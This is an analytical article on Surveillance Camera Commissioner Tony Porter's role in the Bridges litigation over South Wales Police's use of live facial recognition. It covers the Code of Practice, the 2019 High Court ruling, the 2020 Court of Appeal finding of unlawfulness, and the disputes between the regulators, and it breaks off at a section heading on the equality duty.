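# Tony Porter and the Bridges case on police facial recognition

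## The challenge in South Wales and the Commissioner's powers, to early 2019

As Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, Tony Porter promoted good practice in the use of cameras in public places. He held the post when Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, took South Wales Police to court over live facial recognition. Porter joined the case as an intervener, which allowed him to make submissions although he was neither claimant nor defendant. The High Court ruled for the police in September 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that result in August 2020 and found the force's use of the technology unlawful.

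Porter joined Greater Manchester Police in 1982 and by the summer of 2012 was a temporary Assistant Chief Constable coordinating counter-terrorism investigations during the London Olympics, according to the career summary he gave a trade audience in *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (Porter, 2014). He then worked in security at Barclays before becoming Commissioner in March 2014. He accepted the use of cameras but said he was against "bad surveillance", by which he meant surveillance that fell short of proper standards and that the public did not trust.

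### How AFR Locate worked

Live facial recognition software compares faces captured by a camera with images on a police list in real time. The courts and Porter called it automated or automatic facial recognition (AFR). In 2017, South Wales Police began trialling a system it called AFR Locate.

Before each deployment, officers drew up a watchlist of facial images of the people they were looking for. Most were custody photographs from the force's own records. *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019), the first judgment in the case, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Software turned each image into a biometric template, a set of numbers recording measurements of the face. Cameras on a police van or a pole filmed passers-by. The software picked out the faces in the footage, up to five in a frame and ten frames a second, made a template of each and compared it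 with those on the watchlist.

Every comparison produced a similarity score, and a higher score meant that the two faces were more likely to belong to the same person. The system raised an alert only when the score passed a threshold set by the police. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more people who merely resemble somebody on the list. Manufacturers commonly suggest a setting that gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, though most systems let the user choose any value. At a rugby international in November 2017, the South Wales system scanned about 21,500 faces. If the rate is the share of scanned faces that wrongly set off an alert, 0.1% would mean about 21 false alerts that day and 0.001% would probably mean none.

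After an alert, the system operator, who was a police officer, compared the two pictures and decided whether they showed the same person. If the operator thought they did, he could tell officers nearby, who by the force's account made their own assessment before stepping in. Otherwise, nothing more happened. The system immediately deleted the images and templates of people who matched nobody, while the ordinary CCTV footage stayed on file for 31 days.

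On 21 December 2017, the police deployed the system in Queen Street, a busy shopping area of Cardiff. They parked one marked van there and ran the cameras from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Their three watchlists held 919 people, above the force's usual range of 400 to 800, according to the judges. One list held a single person suspected of a serious crime, another held 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third held 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software found ten possible matches. Eight were correct and led to two arrests. Two were wrong, and the judges recorded that there was no intervention in one of them, which suggests that in the other the operator's check failed and officers approached the wrong person.

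The figure of two wrong out of ten covers only the alerts. Working out how often the system wrongly flagged a passer-by would require the number of passers-by it scanned, which the force did not routinely record. Over about 50 deployments it may have scanned as many as 500,000 faces, the overwhelming majority belonging to people who were not suspected of anything.

### Bridges' claim

Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he was in Queen Street that day, six to ten feet from the van, and saw no sign or other warning before he got close to it. He encountered the system again on 27 March 2018, at a protest outside a defence exhibition in Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena. Earlier exhibitions had attracted disorder and two bomb hoaxes, and the police trained their cameras on the entrance. The software made one match all day, correctly identifying a woman who had been convicted of making a false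 bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers passed the information to their commander, took no further action and made no arrests.

The police could not establish whether they had scanned Bridges on either occasion. He was on no watchlist, so the system would have discarded his template immediately, and the CCTV footage no longer existed. South Wales Police could have contested the case on that ground. Instead, it accepted that he had been present and that its cameras had recorded him, because it too wanted early guidance from the courts while the technology was still being trialled.

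He filed the claim on 3 October 2018 with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, and asked for damages and for declarations that the police had broken the law. The history in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) shows that he challenged the force's continuing use of AFR Locate as well as the two deployments. He dropped an argument about freedom of expression and assembly, which left three:

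- The scanning interfered with his private life, contrary to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 8(2) such an interference must, among other things, be "in accordance with the law": it must rest on accessible, foreseeable rules that limit official discretion.
- The police had breached data protection law.
- The police had neglected the public sector equality duty, the duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges said that the force had never considered whether the software produced more false matches for women and for people from ethnic minorities.

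The Article 8 argument drew in Porter's office because no statute dealt specifically with police use of facial recognition. The Biometrics Commissioner, a separate official concerned chiefly with police use of DNA and fingerprints, had complained in an annual report for 2017 that deployment was "running ahead of legislation". If adequate rules existed, some of them had to be in the code of practice that Porter oversaw.

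### What the Commissioner could and could not do

Parliament created the post of Surveillance Camera Commissioner in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The Home Secretary appoints the Commissioner and the Home Office pays for the office, but the Commissioner is independent of the Home Office. The Commissioner's three functions under section 34 of the Act are to encourage compliance with the Home Secretary's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice (the Code), review how it operates, and give advice about it, including on changes and breaches. A separate regulator, the Information Commissioner, enforces data protection law.

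Porter's functions as Surveillance Camera Commissioner relied on persuasion. South Wales Police consulted him about its cameras, and he sat on the board that the Home Secretary set up to coordinate work on police facial recognition. But he could not order a force to stop a deployment or fine it for a bad one. He told the Home Secretary in his *Annual Report 2017/18* (2019), "I have no powers of inspection, audit or sanction, nor do I seek any."

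In 2015 Porter reviewed the Surveillance Camera Code, as ministers had promised Parliament, and 80% of respondents to his survey thought the Commissioner needed enforcement powers. The *Review of the impact and operation of the Surveillance Camera Code* (2016) stated that the lack of powers had not affected his work, but recommended that the government consider giving him limited sanctions to use when public bodies failed to publish information about their cameras. The policing minister, Mike Penning, replied that he was not convinced. In a letter of 28 April 2016, Porter professed to find this confusing, since he had requested no such powers and had only suggested a "future contingency". That is a fair, if slightly lawyerly, reading of the recommendation. He had raised the idea of sanctions himself, but as a fallback, and he did not press it.

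### The Code and the 2018 guidance

The Home Secretary issued the Code in June 2013. It consists of twelve guiding principles with commentary. For example, a camera system should have a specified purpose and meet a pressing need, and its operators should be as open as possible about it and keep no more images than they need. The Code covers facial recognition because the 2012 Act's definition of a surveillance camera system includes anything that processes or checks the images a camera captures.

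The Code's legal force comes from section 33 of the Act. Chief constables, local councils and certain other bodies, the "relevant authorities", must have regard to the Code when they do anything it covers. This means they must take it seriously into account, but they do not have a duty to obey it. Breaking the Code does not in itself expose anyone to civil or criminal proceedings. But the Code is admissible as evidence in such proceedings, and a court may take into account an authority's failure to have regard to it.

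People often asked Porter what use a code was without a penalty. He answered in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Disclosure* (2018), a blog post from that July, that the penalty was in court, where police who had ignored the Code risked undermining their own camera evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service had agreed that police should disclose any such failure to prosecutors. This gives a force a reason to follow the Code for footage it hopes to use at trial. It does much less for a shopper whose face the system scans and deletes within moments, because no prosecution follows in which anyone could raise the failure. The shopper would have to bring a case, as Bridges did.

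Three paragraphs of the Code bear most directly on facial recognition. Under paragraph 3.2.3, any use of it must be clearly justified, proportionate to its stated purpose and "suitably validated", and a human must always intervene before a decision that adversely affects someone. A footnote names the Commissioner as a source of advice on validation. Under paragraph 4.12.1, operators should not introduce a system that may rely on databases supplied by others unless there is regular assessment of whether the underlying data is fit for purpose. Paragraph 4.12.2 calls for a clear policy on whose details go onto the reference database (in a case like this, the watchlist) and for the removal of details the operator no longer needs.

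The officer who checked each alert in Queen Street met the requirement for human intervention, at least in form. The paragraph on watchlists requires the police to have a policy but leaves its content to them. A force could list only dangerous fugitives, or every suspect in its area, and comply either way. The three paragraphs also do not limit where police may set up the cameras. The Court of Appeal later gave great weight to both gaps.

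Porter tried to supply some of the missing detail himself. In October 2018, the month in which Bridges filed his claim, he issued advice to forces under the title *The Police Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology with Surveillance Camera Systems*, and he reissued it unchanged in March 2019. The advice covered how to assess whether a deployment was necessary and proportionate, how to assess risks, and how to use a self-assessment tool that his office had designed. It also included suggestions about the kinds of images to use in watchlists. In a passage that Haddon-Cave and Swift quote, Porter described the technology's potential for intrusion as "arguably consistent with that arising from some forms of covert surveillance". Covert surveillance has its own statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, and its own system of authorisation, but the police's overt use of facial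 recognition had neither.

The 2018 guidance had less legal force than the Code. The Home Secretary had laid the Code before Parliament, and the police had to have regard to it. The guidance was Porter's own reading of the Act and the Code "in the absence of case law", and forces had no duty to consider it. It also appeared too late to affect the two deployments in Bridges' claim.

### Asking for a new Code

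Rewriting the Code was the Home Secretary's responsibility, and in January 2019 Porter said he had spent several years urging the Home Office to update it. The documents generally support this, though his early requests had little to do with facial recognition.

The 2016 review made nine recommendations. Among other things, Porter wanted public bodies to publish details of their cameras, the Code to require a senior officer in each council to take charge of surveillance, and the duty to have regard to the Code to extend to every publicly funded body. He also proposed merging the Code with the Information Commissioner's separate code on cameras. None of the nine recommendations mentions facial recognition. The review did discuss the technology, which Leicestershire Police had used at the Download music festival in June 2015 to some criticism, and it noted confusion over which regulator was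 responsible. But it concluded that the Code was "still robust enough in its present format" to cope with advancing technology.

Ministers did not accept even these modest proposals. In a letter of April 2016, Porter argued that the benefits of amending the Code would outweigh the effort of consulting on it and laying it before both Houses, and complained that Penning had commented on only one of nine recommendations. Penning's successor, Brandon Lewis, replied in full later that year. He pointed out that town-centre camera schemes had gone from 2% to 73% compliance during Porter's tenure, and said he was "not currently persuaded" that amending the Code would do more than Porter's own efforts already did. He preferred other public bodies to adopt the Code voluntarily.

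Facial recognition then became a higher priority for Porter as the police began to use it. In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2016/17* (2018), he described the Metropolitan Police's deployment at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 and insisted that the Code keep pace with such uses. He asked which regulator oversaw the technology and what guidelines governed the databases behind it. He admitted that he did not have all the answers and hoped that the Home Office's long-delayed Biometrics Strategy would provide some. By May 2018 he was asking for more than a revised Code. In *Response to the Big Brother Watch report*, which answered the campaign group's criticisms, he wrote that the public interest demanded "clear legislation" and a coherent regulatory framework.

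In the Biometrics Strategy of June 2018, the Home Office finally undertook to review the Code. Porter welcomed this in his January 2019 report as something he had recommended in the 2016 review. This overstated the review, which had asked for particular amendments and considered the Code fit for new technology as it stood. His case for change had since become much stronger. He now argued that the Code was the only legislation that gave any regulator a specified role over facial recognition. In his view, the Data Protection Act 2018 was not enough on its own, because it dealt with the handling of data and did not by itself provide a legal basis for the surveillance. He also called it "absolute nonsense" that the smallest parish council had to have regard to the Code while the operators of huge transport networks did not.

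Porter called the Home Office's promise encouraging "but hardly cause for celebration". When the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2020) came out in June 2020, the month the Court of Appeal heard Bridges' case, the government had still not published a new Code, and he described its progress as "glacial".

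## The 2019 hearing, the police victory and Porter's warning

In April 2019, while the Home Office was still working on the Code, Porter applied to intervene in Bridges' case, and the court agreed. Lord Justice Haddon-Cave and Mr Justice Swift, sitting as the Divisional Court of the High Court, heard the case in Cardiff from 21 to 23 May. Counsel told them that no court in the world had considered the technology before.

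Porter's barrister, Andrew Sharland QC, made written submissions only. The other intervener, the Information Commissioner, had two barristers. The Government Legal Department instructed both Sharland and the barrister for the Home Secretary. The Home Secretary had joined the case as an interested party and defended the police's legal powers. Porter later listed the lack of "ready recourse to independent legal advice" among the limitations of his office.

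### What the two commissioners told the court

Porter concentrated on the law that supported the police. He said in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's report for 2018/19 that he had argued that the 2012 Act and the Code were key elements in making any deployment "in accordance with the law". The judges quoted his description of the Code as a "full system approach to the regulation of surveillance camera systems". He meant that it set out the standards of law and good practice the government expected and directed operators to the other laws that applied to them.

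Taken alone, that passage is about the Code's breadth, not whether its rules on facial recognition were detailed enough. But it helped the police, who had to show that adequate rules existed.

The Information Commissioner took Bridges' side on this point. Her barrister told the court that police use of the technology lacked a sufficient legal framework and adequate safeguards, according to Monckton Chambers' *Gerry Facenna QC and Eric Metcalfe acting for the Information Commissioner* (2019). The police national database held 12.5 million images, some of people who had not been convicted, and no clear rules determined which images could go on a watchlist. She wanted the law to specify what police could use AFR Locate for and which categories of people they could look for. She also wanted someone independent to authorise each use and each decision to put someone on a watchlist. She did not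 ask for any particular limit on who could be listed, as long as the law set one, but Bridges went further and said that watchlists should contain only "serious criminals at large".

Bridges' barrister, Dan Squires QC, also used Porter's words against the police. He gave the judges a list of officials who had expressed doubts about the law. It included Porter as someone who had queried the legal basis for facial recognition and did not find the existing legislation wholly satisfactory. In a footnote, the judges traced this to the National Surveillance Camera Strategy, which Porter had launched in 2017. Porter had put it more strongly in March 2018, when he told a data privacy conference that the regulatory framework was "not fit to manage the challenges emerging from new surveillance technologies".

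The best defence of Porter's position is probably that a regulator can believe the rules meet the legal minimum and still want better ones. But "not fit" is hard to reconcile with a "full system approach", and Squires was entitled to point to Porter's doubts. The judges never discussed them. They dealt only with a similar admission in the Home Secretary's Biometrics Strategy, which had accepted that oversight "could be strengthened further". They took this as a pragmatic recognition that the government could, and perhaps should, do more to codify the rules.

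### Whether scanning a face interferes with private life

The adequacy of the rules mattered only if the scanning interfered with private life. South Wales Police argued that it did not, because people in a public street expect cameras and the software discarded an unmatched face almost instantly, without any officer seeing the biometric data.

Haddon-Cave and Swift rejected this. The software extracted information that identified a person as precisely as a fingerprint does, and under Article 8 it was enough that the police captured and processed it, even momentarily. Porter's 2018 guidance helped Bridges on this point. The judges said they were "fortified" in their view because both commissioners shared it. They cited Porter's warning that facial recognition in crowded places would significantly increase a camera system's capacity to intrude, and his comparison with covert surveillance.

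But the judges did not accept the comparison when they considered safeguards. South Wales Police advertised its deployments on social media, put notices on its vans and handed out leaflets, so the judges held that AFR Locate was not covert. Earlier cases that had required a judge or an independent official to approve secret surveillance therefore gave no guidance. This removed much of the argument for independent authorisation, although the judges also thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know it.

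### The "in accordance with the law" test

To pass this test, an interference with private life must have some basis in domestic law, and the rules must be accessible and foreseeable. Accessible rules are published and comprehensible. Foreseeable rules let people work out how a power may affect them and do not give officials discretion so broad that its limits depend on the will of whoever uses it. The aim is to protect people from arbitrary treatment.

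The test does not require the rules to be in a statute, provided that they operate within a framework of law and there are effective means of enforcing them. The rules also do not have to answer every possible question in advance.

Bridges first argued that the police could not use the system at all without a specific statute, like those for fingerprints and DNA. The judges answered that police officers have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the power to gather information for that purpose. They said Parliament had legislated for fingerprints and DNA swabs because taking them would otherwise be an assault, whereas using a camera involves no physical contact. They called AFR Locate "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets", though they had earlier said that it "goes much further than the simple taking of a photograph". The first description concerned physical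 intrusion and the second concerned privacy, but they still seem somewhat inconsistent.

He also argued that, even if the police had this power, too few rules controlled it. The judges said that a new technology does not always need its own law, and that three layers of rules, on top of the common law, were enough to control the power.

The Data Protection Act 2018 requires the police to process personal data lawfully and fairly, for specified purposes, and to keep no more of it than they need. They may process biometric data to identify somebody only when this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. These principles are general and do not mention watchlists or camera vans, but the judges relied on earlier cases in which general standards had been enough.

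The judges dealt with the Code in three short paragraphs. They noted its legal status, summarised the subjects of its twelve principles and singled out the rule on human intervention as important. Then they quoted Porter's "full system approach" and added, "We agree with that submission." They did not examine how far the Code restricted the choice of names or locations. In a footnote, they said the 2018 guidance explained how the Code's principles applied to facial recognition but did not itself create "any legally enforceable standard".

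South Wales Police had a Standard Operating Procedure with criteria for compiling watchlists, rules on signs and retention periods, and instructions for dealing with a match. Before each deployment, officers also recorded its purpose and the reasons for it in a report. A third document set out the force's policy on processing sensitive data. The force could change these policies, and none was in final form, but the judges held that the police were legally bound to follow them while they lasted.

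The judges concluded that these layers together made the use of AFR Locate foreseeable enough. In their view, it was "neither necessary nor practical" for legislation to list the offences that could put somebody on a watchlist, and the data protection principles would prevent arbitrary decisions. The force might well improve its policies during the trial, but this did not prove that they were already deficient. But the judges said the legal framework would need periodic review as the technology developed.

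The difficulty with this reasoning is that, although the layers added up to a good deal of procedure, the police largely set their own limits on which faces to look for. Data protection law required the choice to be necessary, but the Code left the policy on watchlists to the force. South Wales Police set no minimum seriousness of offence for its watchlists and sometimes included people who were merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

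In the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020), prepared for the appeal, Bridges' lawyers argued that the whole framework amounted to a requirement that the police use facial recognition only when it was necessary and proportionate. They dismissed the Code as a document about conventional CCTV that predated police use of facial recognition and contained one provision on it. The Code has more than one relevant provision, since it also covers the databases behind such systems, but this does little to weaken their argument.

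Some of the three layers the judges described also came after the deployments Bridges complained of. The Data Protection Act 2018 took effect about two months after the second deployment, and the police published their Standard Operating Procedure only that November. The judges discussed the 2018 Act instead of its 1998 predecessor for convenience. The timing makes little difference to Bridges' challenge to the continuing use of AFR Locate. But at the time of the Queen Street deployment in December 2017, the Code was the main part of the three layers that already existed in the form the judges described.

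The Divisional Court's *Press Summary* (2019) of 4 September records that Bridges lost on everything else too. The judges found both deployments proportionate and consistent with data protection law, although they left open whether the force's policy on sensitive data was detailed enough. They also held that the police had met the public sector equality duty, because in April 2017 the force had no specific reason to suspect that its software was less reliable for women or ethnic minorities.

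### No "green light"

Porter responded a week later, on 11 September, in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The use of facial recognition technology by South Wales police* (2019). He urged the police to be cautious about treating the judgment as "a green light for the generic deployment of AFR" (Thompson, *Facial recognition ruling not a “green light” for deployment*, in the trade publication *Police Professional*, 2019). He said facial recognition was an intrusive tool with implications for human rights and public confidence.

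Porter also said in the statement that the judgment gave "a heightened sense of confidence" that facial recognition would be lawful in appropriate circumstances, provided that forces demonstrably stayed within the legal framework and governed its use well. He promised to update his 2018 guidance to reflect the judges' observations.

His caution was a fair reading of the judgment. Haddon-Cave and Swift ruled only on how South Wales Police had used the system so far, and they said that anyone affected by a future deployment could require the force to justify it on its facts. But the Data Protection Act and the Code applied to every police force in England and Wales, so another force with suitable policies of its own could have relied on most of the court's reasoning about the legal framework. The ruling was therefore more useful to other forces than Porter's warning might suggest.

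Porter still wanted the law changed after the police won. In his September 2019 newsletter, he reported the result without comment but linked to an *Evening Standard* article about his fears for the future. He had told the newspaper that, without controls on new surveillance technology, people might end up cupping their hands over their mouths to keep conversations private. Bridges wanted to appeal, but the Divisional Court refused him permission on 27 September, so he had to ask the Court of Appeal.

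### The argument over a new code

The Information Commissioner also thought the police could read too much into the ruling. In the *Information Commissioner's Opinion*, which her office (the ICO) published on 31 October 2019, she said she respected the decision but did not regard it as a "blanket authorisation". She had argued in court that the legal framework was insufficient. She now said instead that it could be clearer, more precise and more foreseeable, and she called on the government to issue a "statutory and binding code of practice".

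Her proposed code would build on the standards in the Surveillance Camera Code but deal specifically with police use of live facial recognition and other biometric technology. It would explain how to weigh the benefits of a deployment against the intrusion of scanning faces on a large scale. She expected that without the code, police forces would judge inconsistently when the technology was necessary and proportionate, and that the problem would grow as more forces began using it.

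Watchlists varied widely in size across the deployments her staff had observed. The ICO (2019) gave the figures in an investigation report published the same day. The Metropolitan Police had used a watchlist of 306 people at a shopping centre in July 2018 and one of 2,500 in Romford in January 2019. South Wales Police had used one of 830 in Cardiff in February 2019. Different operations may justify lists of different sizes, so none of these was necessarily wrong, but the Code had no rule that a force could have used to decide which size was appropriate. The ICO also cited the judges' remark about codifying the rules to support its case for considering a code "at the earliest opportunity".

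Porter replied the next day in a Surveillance Camera Commissioner blog post, *Regulating law enforcement use of automatic facial recognition* (2019). He welcomed her findings on data protection but saw no need for another code. The existing code already covered facial recognition and had a statutory basis, and the Home Office was already revising it, so it could become the code she wanted. "We don't need to reinvent the wheel," he wrote. He repeated his "green light" warning and said he would consult the other regulators when he updated his guidance.

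In making this case, he slightly overstated the judgment. He wrote that the court had acknowledged his guidance as "a key element of the framework", but the judges had mentioned it in a footnote and said that it created no enforceable standard. His claim about the Code was better supported, since the judges had plainly treated it as one of the three layers.

Porter also saw a difficulty in the Information Commissioner's advice that police would find it easier to justify deployments that were targeted, intelligence-led, limited in time and narrow in scope. He wondered whether such deployments might begin to resemble directed surveillance, a form of covert surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. If so, a force that narrowed its deployments to satisfy data protection law could have to deal with that Act and another regulator, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

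Part of the disagreement was about who should regulate surveillance. Porter regarded data protection as only one aspect of surveillance regulation, and in his 2018/19 report he opposed moving his functions to the ICO because that would split oversight of overt and covert surveillance between two bodies. He also rejected a separate code for every biometric technology. He wanted one Code, still based on general principles, with stronger guidance on how police should authorise and use facial recognition.

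The two commissioners were fairly close on content, since both wanted more detailed rules and were willing to start from the existing Code. They differed more on legal force. The Information Commissioner wanted a binding code, and Porter's post did not address that part of her proposal. The Home Secretary could add any amount of detail to the Surveillance Camera Code, but the police would still be required only to have regard to it. Parliament would have had to change the law to make it binding.

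## The 2020 appeal: Porter's submissions and the finding of unlawfulness

Bridges got permission to appeal on five grounds. Sir Terence Etherton, Dame Victoria Sharp and Lord Justice Singh heard the case by video link from 23 to 25 June 2020. Porter had relied on written submissions in Cardiff, but his barristers, Andrew Sharland QC and Stephen Kosmin, appeared at this hearing. Their chambers, 11KBW (2020), described the case as the first in the world in which an appeal court had considered facial recognition.

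The two sides had less to argue about than in 2019. South Wales Police now accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life, and Bridges accepted that the police's common law powers allowed them to use AFR Locate. Most of the argument therefore concerned the first ground, whether the rules were good enough to make the system's use "in accordance with the law". In the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, Bridges's lawyers asked for "robust constraints" on police discretion. Bridges did not contend that the police could never use live facial recognition lawfully.

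### Porter's submissions

Dan Squires QC, for Bridges, argued that the judges should assess the law by what it would permit. He said that if the police connected the country's CCTV cameras to the software, they could follow a person from place to place. Sharland, for Porter, submitted that the appeal concerned only the use of the system in South Wales, not any future national use.

Sharland also said that a force's local policies could count as law for the purposes of Article 8. He cited *Munjaz v United Kingdom*, a case about Ashworth, a high security hospital that secluded some patients under its own policy. The European Court of Human Rights had held that the policy made the limits of the hospital's discretion clear enough to protect patients from arbitrary treatment. The Court of Appeal accepted both of Sharland's points.

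The points helped South Wales Police at first. The case no longer concerned nationwide tracking, and the force could win without a new statute or national rules if its own published policies limited its officers' discretion. But the outcome then depended on the content of those policies, and the force lost on that issue.

It is unclear how far Porter defended the existing rules. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) contains only part of his argument and does not give his position on each ground. Deka Chambers' *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020), an account of the hearing, lists him among those who supported the police on the first ground, along with the Home Secretary and the Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales. One of the chambers' barristers was junior counsel for the Home Secretary, so the account comes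 from the police's side. Porter himself wrote on the day of the judgment, in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *What next for automated facial recognition* (2020), that the court, "like me", had found the framework insufficient. He may have argued that local policies can count as law without arguing that these policies were adequate, but the judgment does not show whether he did.

Pete Fussey, Lorna Woods and Daragh Murray, all of the University of Essex, contributed to Porter's submission, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Essex research and expertise informs facial recognition judgement*. They drew on a 2019 study of the Metropolitan Police's trials, for which Fussey and Murray had watched live operations. The study had concluded that those deployments were not in accordance with the law, and that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where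 to set up the cameras.

The Court of Appeal later found the same two faults in South Wales. The judges did not mention the Essex research, and Bridges' lawyers had made both complaints in their written argument in April, so the match does not show that the research influenced the judgment.

### The letter the judges refused

Porter also tried to introduce new evidence, a letter that he and others had sent to the Home Secretary on 4 December 2019. The letter concerned the Home Office's Oversight and Advisory Board on police facial recognition, of which he was a member. The Divisional Court had mentioned the Board in passing, and Porter and the Home Secretary had since disagreed about its role. According to the government's page on the *Law Enforcement Facial Images and New Biometrics Oversight and Advisory Board*, the Board last met in September 2019, the month of the Divisional Court's judgment,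 and other arrangements later replaced it.

Richard O'Brien, for the Home Secretary, objected to the letter. The Government Legal Department had again instructed the barristers on both sides of the dispute, Porter's and the Home Secretary's. The judges agreed with O'Brien. They called the Board "at most a peripheral point", noted that the Divisional Court had not relied on it in assessing the legal framework, and said the letter did not affect their conclusions.

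That ruling was sensible on the question before the judges, because a committee that coordinates policy does not limit whom an officer can put on a watchlist, however well it works. The judges also read the Information Commissioner's opinion of October 2019 and found it "interesting", but it did not change their decision or their reasons.

### How precise the rules had to be

The judges gave their unanimous decision on 11 August 2020. They first considered how precise the law needed to be. Jason Beer QC, for the police, proposed a "relativist approach", in which more intrusive measures require more precise rules. Squires and the judges were willing to accept this, but the judges rejected Beer's further argument that AFR Locate was less intrusive than ordinary CCTV.

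The Court of Appeal placed AFR Locate between two earlier cases. In *Catt*, the police had kept records of a peace campaigner's attendance at public protests, and the UK Supreme Court held that data protection law, a police code and administrative guidance were enough to regulate this. In *S v United Kingdom*, the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated their rights. AFR Locate was more intrusive than the records in *Catt* because it was new, worked automatically and processed sensitive data about large numbers of people of no interest to the police.

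The Court of Appeal accepted much of the Divisional Court's analysis but held that the rules left "too much discretion" to individual officers. The rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or set clear criteria for where the police could use the system. The judges called these the "who question" and the "where question".

The Court of Appeal also found the Divisional Court's remarks about reviewing the framework in future "a little curious". It said that an interference either is in accordance with the law or is not, and that trying out a new technology does not exempt the police from this requirement.

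### Who could go on a watchlist

Nobody suggested that the Data Protection Act's general necessity test was enough by itself, so the judges asked Beer where the force's own documents limited who could be put on a watchlist.

He pointed first to a Privacy Impact Assessment, which said that a watchlist could include people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges regarded all but the last category as objective. The intelligence category could in effect cover anyone who interested the police, so it left the choice to the individual officer. Bridges' lawyers had given the example of a member of a peaceful protest movement, who could not tell from the rules whether the police might list them to gather intelligence.

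The force's later Data Protection Impact Assessment omitted the intelligence category. The judges said this did not help. The force now had two documents that differed on who the system was meant to find, and neither had a rule to stop an officer from adding a name to the watchlist.

The Standard Operating Procedure was more detailed, but little of it concerned who could be listed. Officers were to consider the size of the list, the quality and source of the images, and the rationale for including each person. A list was capped at 2,000 images because of the force's contract with its supplier, and false alerts were not supposed to exceed one in 1,000. The rule that came closest to limiting who could be listed was that children would not ordinarily appear, but this was because the software was less accurate on immature faces, and there was an exception for children at significant risk of harm.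 The judges held that the procedure did not govern who could be put on a watchlist "in the first place".

The judges declined to write the missing policy and said any new one would have to respect the police practice of neither confirming nor denying certain information. Bridges' lawyers had complained that this practice would usually prevent people from finding out whether they were on a watchlist. The force had told Bridges that he had never been on one, but they thought it inconceivable that the police would routinely do the same for others. The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore promised the public clearer criteria for watchlists but gave no one a way to check whether the police had applied them in a particular case.

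### Where the police could use it

Beer had even less to cite on where the force could use the technology. He pointed to a passage in the Data Protection Impact Assessment which said that, because the technology was on trial, the force had used it at "all event types", from large music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The judges replied that this only described past use and set no rule for what the force could do. If anything, its breadth added to their concern.

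The force's procedure did say that, wherever possible, a "Silver Commander", the officer in charge of tactics for an operation, should make the decision. The judges did not think that an officer's seniority could replace criteria for the decision. For example, they said the procedure did not require the police to have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist would be at the location. Bridges' lawyers had suggested much the same requirement. In 2026 the High Court held that a Metropolitan Police policy did contain adequate limits on location, according to 11KBW's *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth for successful Met Commissioner*.

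The judges thought a good answer to the "who" question might often settle the "where" question too, since the police would go where they expected to find the people on the list. That is persuasive for a short list of named fugitives, but much less so for a list like the one in Queen Street, which included every suspect in the force's area. The police can expect to find somebody on a list that long in almost any busy shopping street. A broad watchlist therefore also weakens the limit on location, a problem the judgment does not deal with.

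The judges considered it crucial that unmatched faces were deleted almost instantly. They said the rules should require this existing practice, since a policy document that merely described it was not enough.

### What the Code and Porter's guidance lacked

The Divisional Court had adopted Porter's description of the Code as a "full system approach". The Court of Appeal repeated the phrase when it summarised the earlier judgment but did not use it in its own reasoning. It called the Code "general in its scope" and quoted the three paragraphs that deal with facial recognition. The judges said that, since the Code already covered such matters, it could in principle also set requirements for including people on a watchlist and specify what police policies should contain about where deployments take place.

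The judges did not require either change. They said that whether the rules belonged in the Code or in each force's own policies was "not a matter for this Court". But they thought it might be prudent for local policies to be consistent, and that the Home Secretary might appropriately amend the Code to address this.

This gave Porter some judicial support for revising the Code. In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's report for 2018/19, he had written that he still believed the answer was "a more robust Surveillance Camera Code of Practice". But his own successful submission weakened the argument that the law required one. If local policies could count as law, South Wales Police could in principle fix the defects by rewriting its own documents, and the Home Secretary could leave the Code alone. The judges had said only that somebody must publish clearer rules, nationally or locally, so the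 Academy of Social Sciences went too far in reporting that the case had shown new, more specific legislation to be necessary.

Porter's 2018 guidance had a short passage on the images in a watchlist, but it did not set out what forces' policies should contain about who could be listed or where the system could be used. The judges called these omissions "the two critical defects in the current legal framework".

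Porter had written the guidance and could have addressed both questions in it without asking ministers. The police would probably still have lost, since the guidance was not binding and came too late for both deployments. But addressing the questions might have prompted South Wales Police to write better policies before the case reached the Court of Appeal.

### Data protection and the failed grounds

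Bridges also won his challenge to the force's Data Protection Impact Assessment, largely because he had won on the first ground. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires such an assessment to cover the risks to people's rights and the measures that will address them. South Wales Police had considered Article 8 but wrongly concluded that its use of the system would comply. It had therefore not properly assessed the risks created by its officers' excessive discretion, or said how it would deal with them.

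Bridges lost his challenge to the force's policy document for sensitive data. Both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force, and the Court of Appeal held that the Divisional Court had been entitled to leave the document's adequacy undecided. The police had since revised it to follow new guidance from the Information Commissioner.

He also lost on proportionality. His lawyers calculated that an average deployment scanned about 12,000 faces and led to 0.88 arrests, generally for relatively minor offences. They wanted the court to weigh the benefits against the intrusion on all 12,000 people. The judges refused, because Bridges had complained about the use of the system against him. In any event, they said, the effect on each passer-by was negligible, and the number of other people affected did not give it more weight. They accepted that counting everyone might be right in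 a challenge to a general policy.

### The equality duty and the 290 alerts

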